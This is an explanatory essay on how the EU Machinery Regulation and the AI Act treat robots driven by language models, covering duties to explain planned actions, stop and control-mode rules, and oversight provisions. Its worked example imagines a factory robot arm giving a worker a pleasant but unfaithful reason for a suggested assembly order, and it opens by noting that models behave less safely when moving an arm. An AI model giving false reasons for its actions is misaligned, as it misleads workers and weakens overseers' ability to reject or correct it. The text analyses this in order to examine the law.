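At the same time, Google DeepMind published a safety test containing hundreds of harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones. Its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier model, Gemini Robotics ER 2. Neither figure is for the model that moved the robots' arms in the factories. The earlier experiments on refusals showed that a model can behave much less safely when it controls an arm than when it only answers questions.

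### The duty to communicate "what" and "why"

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Point 1.1.6(g) of Annex III, which covers design and construction, requires manufacturers, where relevant, to adapt certain machines to respond to people appropriately, for example through words or gestures. Such a machine must also communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible manner, including "what it is going to do and why".

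This is close to a legal duty to explain, but it covers only machines designed to have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and to work at varying levels of autonomy. It also protects only operators, whom the regulation defines as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A colleague who is just passing through the danger zone is an "exposed person", but the regulation does not require the robot to explain its plans to them.

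The duty is also on a list of ergonomic principles that manufacturers must take into account when they reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress. Another is to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which is roughly what people had to do when they supervised the walking robot Spot without alerts. The clause thus treats explanation as part of making a machine comfortable to work with, and it does not give workers a general right to question the robot.

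Lawyers and engineers disagree about which robots count as self-evolving. The regulation's list of definitions does not include the term, and Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it may apply much more widely than many technologists assume. A narrow reading covers only machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, while a broad one also covers machines whose behaviour came from machine learning, even if it no longer changes.

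The regulation's wording gives the narrow reading some support. The introductory recitals describe advanced machines that "can learn to perform new actions" and become more autonomous. Under Annex III, manufacturers must also assess hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves during its life. A robot arm whose language model never changes after sale might therefore escape the duty to explain, while one that learns each worker's habits would probably be covered. This would be odd, because the worker may find the unchanging model just as hard to understand.

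It is also uncertain whether the regulation covers home robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU law on low-voltage electrical equipment or the one on radio equipment. A wireless home robot could qualify for that exclusion if the authorities class it as a household appliance. However, the recitals also refer to consumers who use machinery, so domestic use alone is not enough to exclude a robot. This uncertainty does not affect the first NEOs, which are going to homes in the United States.

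### Stops and control modes

The rules on stopping are much clearer than the rule on explaining, and they apply to machines whether or not they evolve. Annex III distinguishes three kinds of stop:

| Stop | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Normal stop | Brings the machine safely to a complete stop, takes priority over starting, and then cuts the power to the motors or other actuators |
| Operational stop | Leaves the power on where the work requires it, while the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state |
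| Emergency stop | Is easy to see and quick to reach, works in every operating mode, and ends the danger as fast as possible without creating new risks |

An operational stop suits a robot that has to hold a heavy part still, as does the separate holding program suggested earlier for vision-language-action models. The regulation also forbids a machine to drop or throw what it is holding, even if the power or the network connection fails. A gripper that opens when it loses power could therefore be illegal. Emergency stops must back up other safeguards, not replace them, and releasing one must not restart the machine.

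Other rules cover who controls the machine. If a machine has modes that need different protective measures, it must have a selector that can be locked in each position, or another method that restricts certain functions to certain operators. The chosen mode overrides all others except the emergency stop. If a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, except for stop controls. A remote operator and a worker beside a robot arm should therefore not be able to steer it from separate controls at once, but both should be able to stop it.

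These rules fit a clean takeover better than continuous blending. A manufacturer could treat blending as a separate mode, but would have to show that the combined movement is safe. A person must normally restart a stopped machine deliberately, although a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. An arm that takes back control as soon as the person lets go of the joystick would probably have to rely on that exception.

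For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the European Union also requires the control system to keep them within their defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct these machines at all times to keep them safe. A language model may therefore generate new ways of doing a job, but it may not expand the job beyond the manufacturer's limits.

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots (revised in 2025), gives engineers more detailed instructions. It distinguishes an emergency stop, which a person triggers, from a protective stop, which a safeguard such as a light curtain can trigger, and automatic operation from manual modes. In the reduced-speed manual mode, the arm may move no faster than 250 millimetres per second, and only while the person holds an enabling switch in its middle position. The arm stops if the person lets go of the switch or squeezes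 it hard in alarm. These requirements concern movement, so a robot can meet them without explaining its actions.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

People discussing explanations often confuse separate provisions of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Article 13 covers information for the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system, such as a factory. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must supply instructions on the system's abilities and limits and make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it.

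Only Article 86 gives a right to affected individuals. A person can ask a deployer to explain a high-risk system's role in a decision, and the main elements of that decision, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only certain systems on the act's list of high-risk uses, such as those used to recruit or manage workers.

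In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed when these rules apply and what they cover. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. However, the amendment also moved machinery into a group of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly, and Articles 13 and 14 are not among them. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, says that in practice this exempts machinery from the act's technical obligations.

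The European Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect those for high-risk AI, including the ones on information and oversight. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission adopts them, it is unclear how closely they will follow Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act. The Commission does not have to carry over Article 86.

| Provision | Who must act, and for whom | What it provides | Date | Collaborative robots covered |
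|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.1.6(g) | Manufacturer, for the operator | Planned actions and reasons | 20 January 2027 | Those with self-evolving behaviour and varying autonomy |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider, for the deployer | Instructions and interpretable output | 2 December 2027 for listed uses | Not directly as machinery; equivalent rules due by August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider, for the people who oversee the system | Means to understand, override and stop it | 2 December 2027 for listed uses | Not directly as machinery; equivalent rules due by August 2028 |
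| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer, for the affected person | Explanation of a significant decision | 2 August 2026 | Only those that also have a listed high-risk use |

Article 86 still applies from the act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems on the list as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A worker who invoked the right before then would probably face the objection that no system yet legally counts as high-risk.

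Even the future machinery requirements will not reach every language-driven robot. They cover AI that the AI Act classes as high-risk and that is either a machine itself or a safety component of one. The European Union explains in the amendment that an AI system does not perform a safety function if its sole purpose is to assist users, improve performance or add convenience. This distinguishes a program that detects a hand in the arm's path from a chatbot that suggests which part to fit next. But the definition of a safety component also includes components whose failure endangers people, so a model that moves the arm directly could still qualify.

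### One suggestion, several duties

Suppose a worker and a robot arm assemble pumps in a German factory in 2029. They normally fit the cover before the motor, but one day the arm suggests fitting the motor first and says, "That way you won't have to reach over the housing." The new order does save the worker that reach. But the stated reason is not a faithful explanation of the suggestion, because the model learned the order from videos of a different product and would have suggested it for any pump.

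The rules on stopping and control apply whatever the robot says. The worker must be able to stop the arm, and if the robot has self-evolving behaviour, the new order of steps must stay within its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must also prevent foreseeable human errors from causing hazards. If fitting the motor first leaves a heavy housing unsupported, a worker who accepts the robot's suggestion because it sounds considerate is making a foreseeable error, and the worker's agreement would not excuse the manufacturer's design.

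The robot arm's duty to explain itself depends mainly on whether it is self-evolving. If its model has not changed since the sale, the manufacturer can argue that point 1.1.6(g) does not apply. If the arm learns from each shift, the duty probably applies, but only to the arm's planned actions. A suggestion that the worker carries out alone may not count as a planned action. If the arm will hold the motor while the worker bolts it down, that is a planned action, and the arm must communicate what it will do and why.

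The sentence about reaching over the housing is comprehensible, but it does not tell the worker why the arm made the suggestion, so on the most natural reading it fails the second half of the duty. The regulation requires the reason behind the machine's action, so a manufacturer would have only a weak defence in arguing that the clause exists to reduce stress and that a pleasant, plausible reason does this as well as a true one. Still, the clause includes no test of whether an explanation is faithful, and an inspector who heard only the sentence would have no grounds to doubt it.

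The manufacturer might also argue that nobody can reliably extract the true reason from a language model. Annex III partly allows for this by requiring the manufacturer only to come as close as possible to an objective that the state of the art makes unattainable. But an ordinary program could choose the assembly order, as in the earlier drill-bit example. If that design was practical for this pump, the difficulty results from the manufacturer's choice to use a language model and does little to excuse a false reason.

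The required records might not reveal the problem either. The control system of a self-evolving machine must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions made by software-based safety systems. The data must be kept for a year, but only so that the manufacturer can prove compliance to the authorities. The choice of assembly order may not count as a safety-related decision, and this rule gives the worker no right to see the data. An inspector could learn more by changing the pump so that the worker no longer has to reach over the housing, then checking whether the arm still makes the same suggestion.

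The duties modelled on Articles 13 and 14 would probably not apply if the model only offers suggestions to help the worker. If they did apply, giving a fluent but unfaithful reason would not automatically breach them. Article 13 is mainly about what the factory needs to know to use the system properly, so a manual could warn that the robot's reasons may not reflect how it chose, though this would do little to help a worker who never reads the manual. Under Article 14, the worker must be able to reject the suggestion, and a persuasive false reason makes that harder in practice, even if the button for rejecting it works.

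Article 86 does not give the worker a right to an explanation in this case, because changing the order of two assembly steps has no legal or similarly significant effect on them. The worker could demand one if the factory used the same system to evaluate its workers and then moved this one to a lower-paid job for rejecting too many of the arm's suggestions, because managing workers is on the list of high-risk uses. The factory would have to explain the system's actual role and the main elements of its own decision, so it could not just repeat a reason that the language model had made up.
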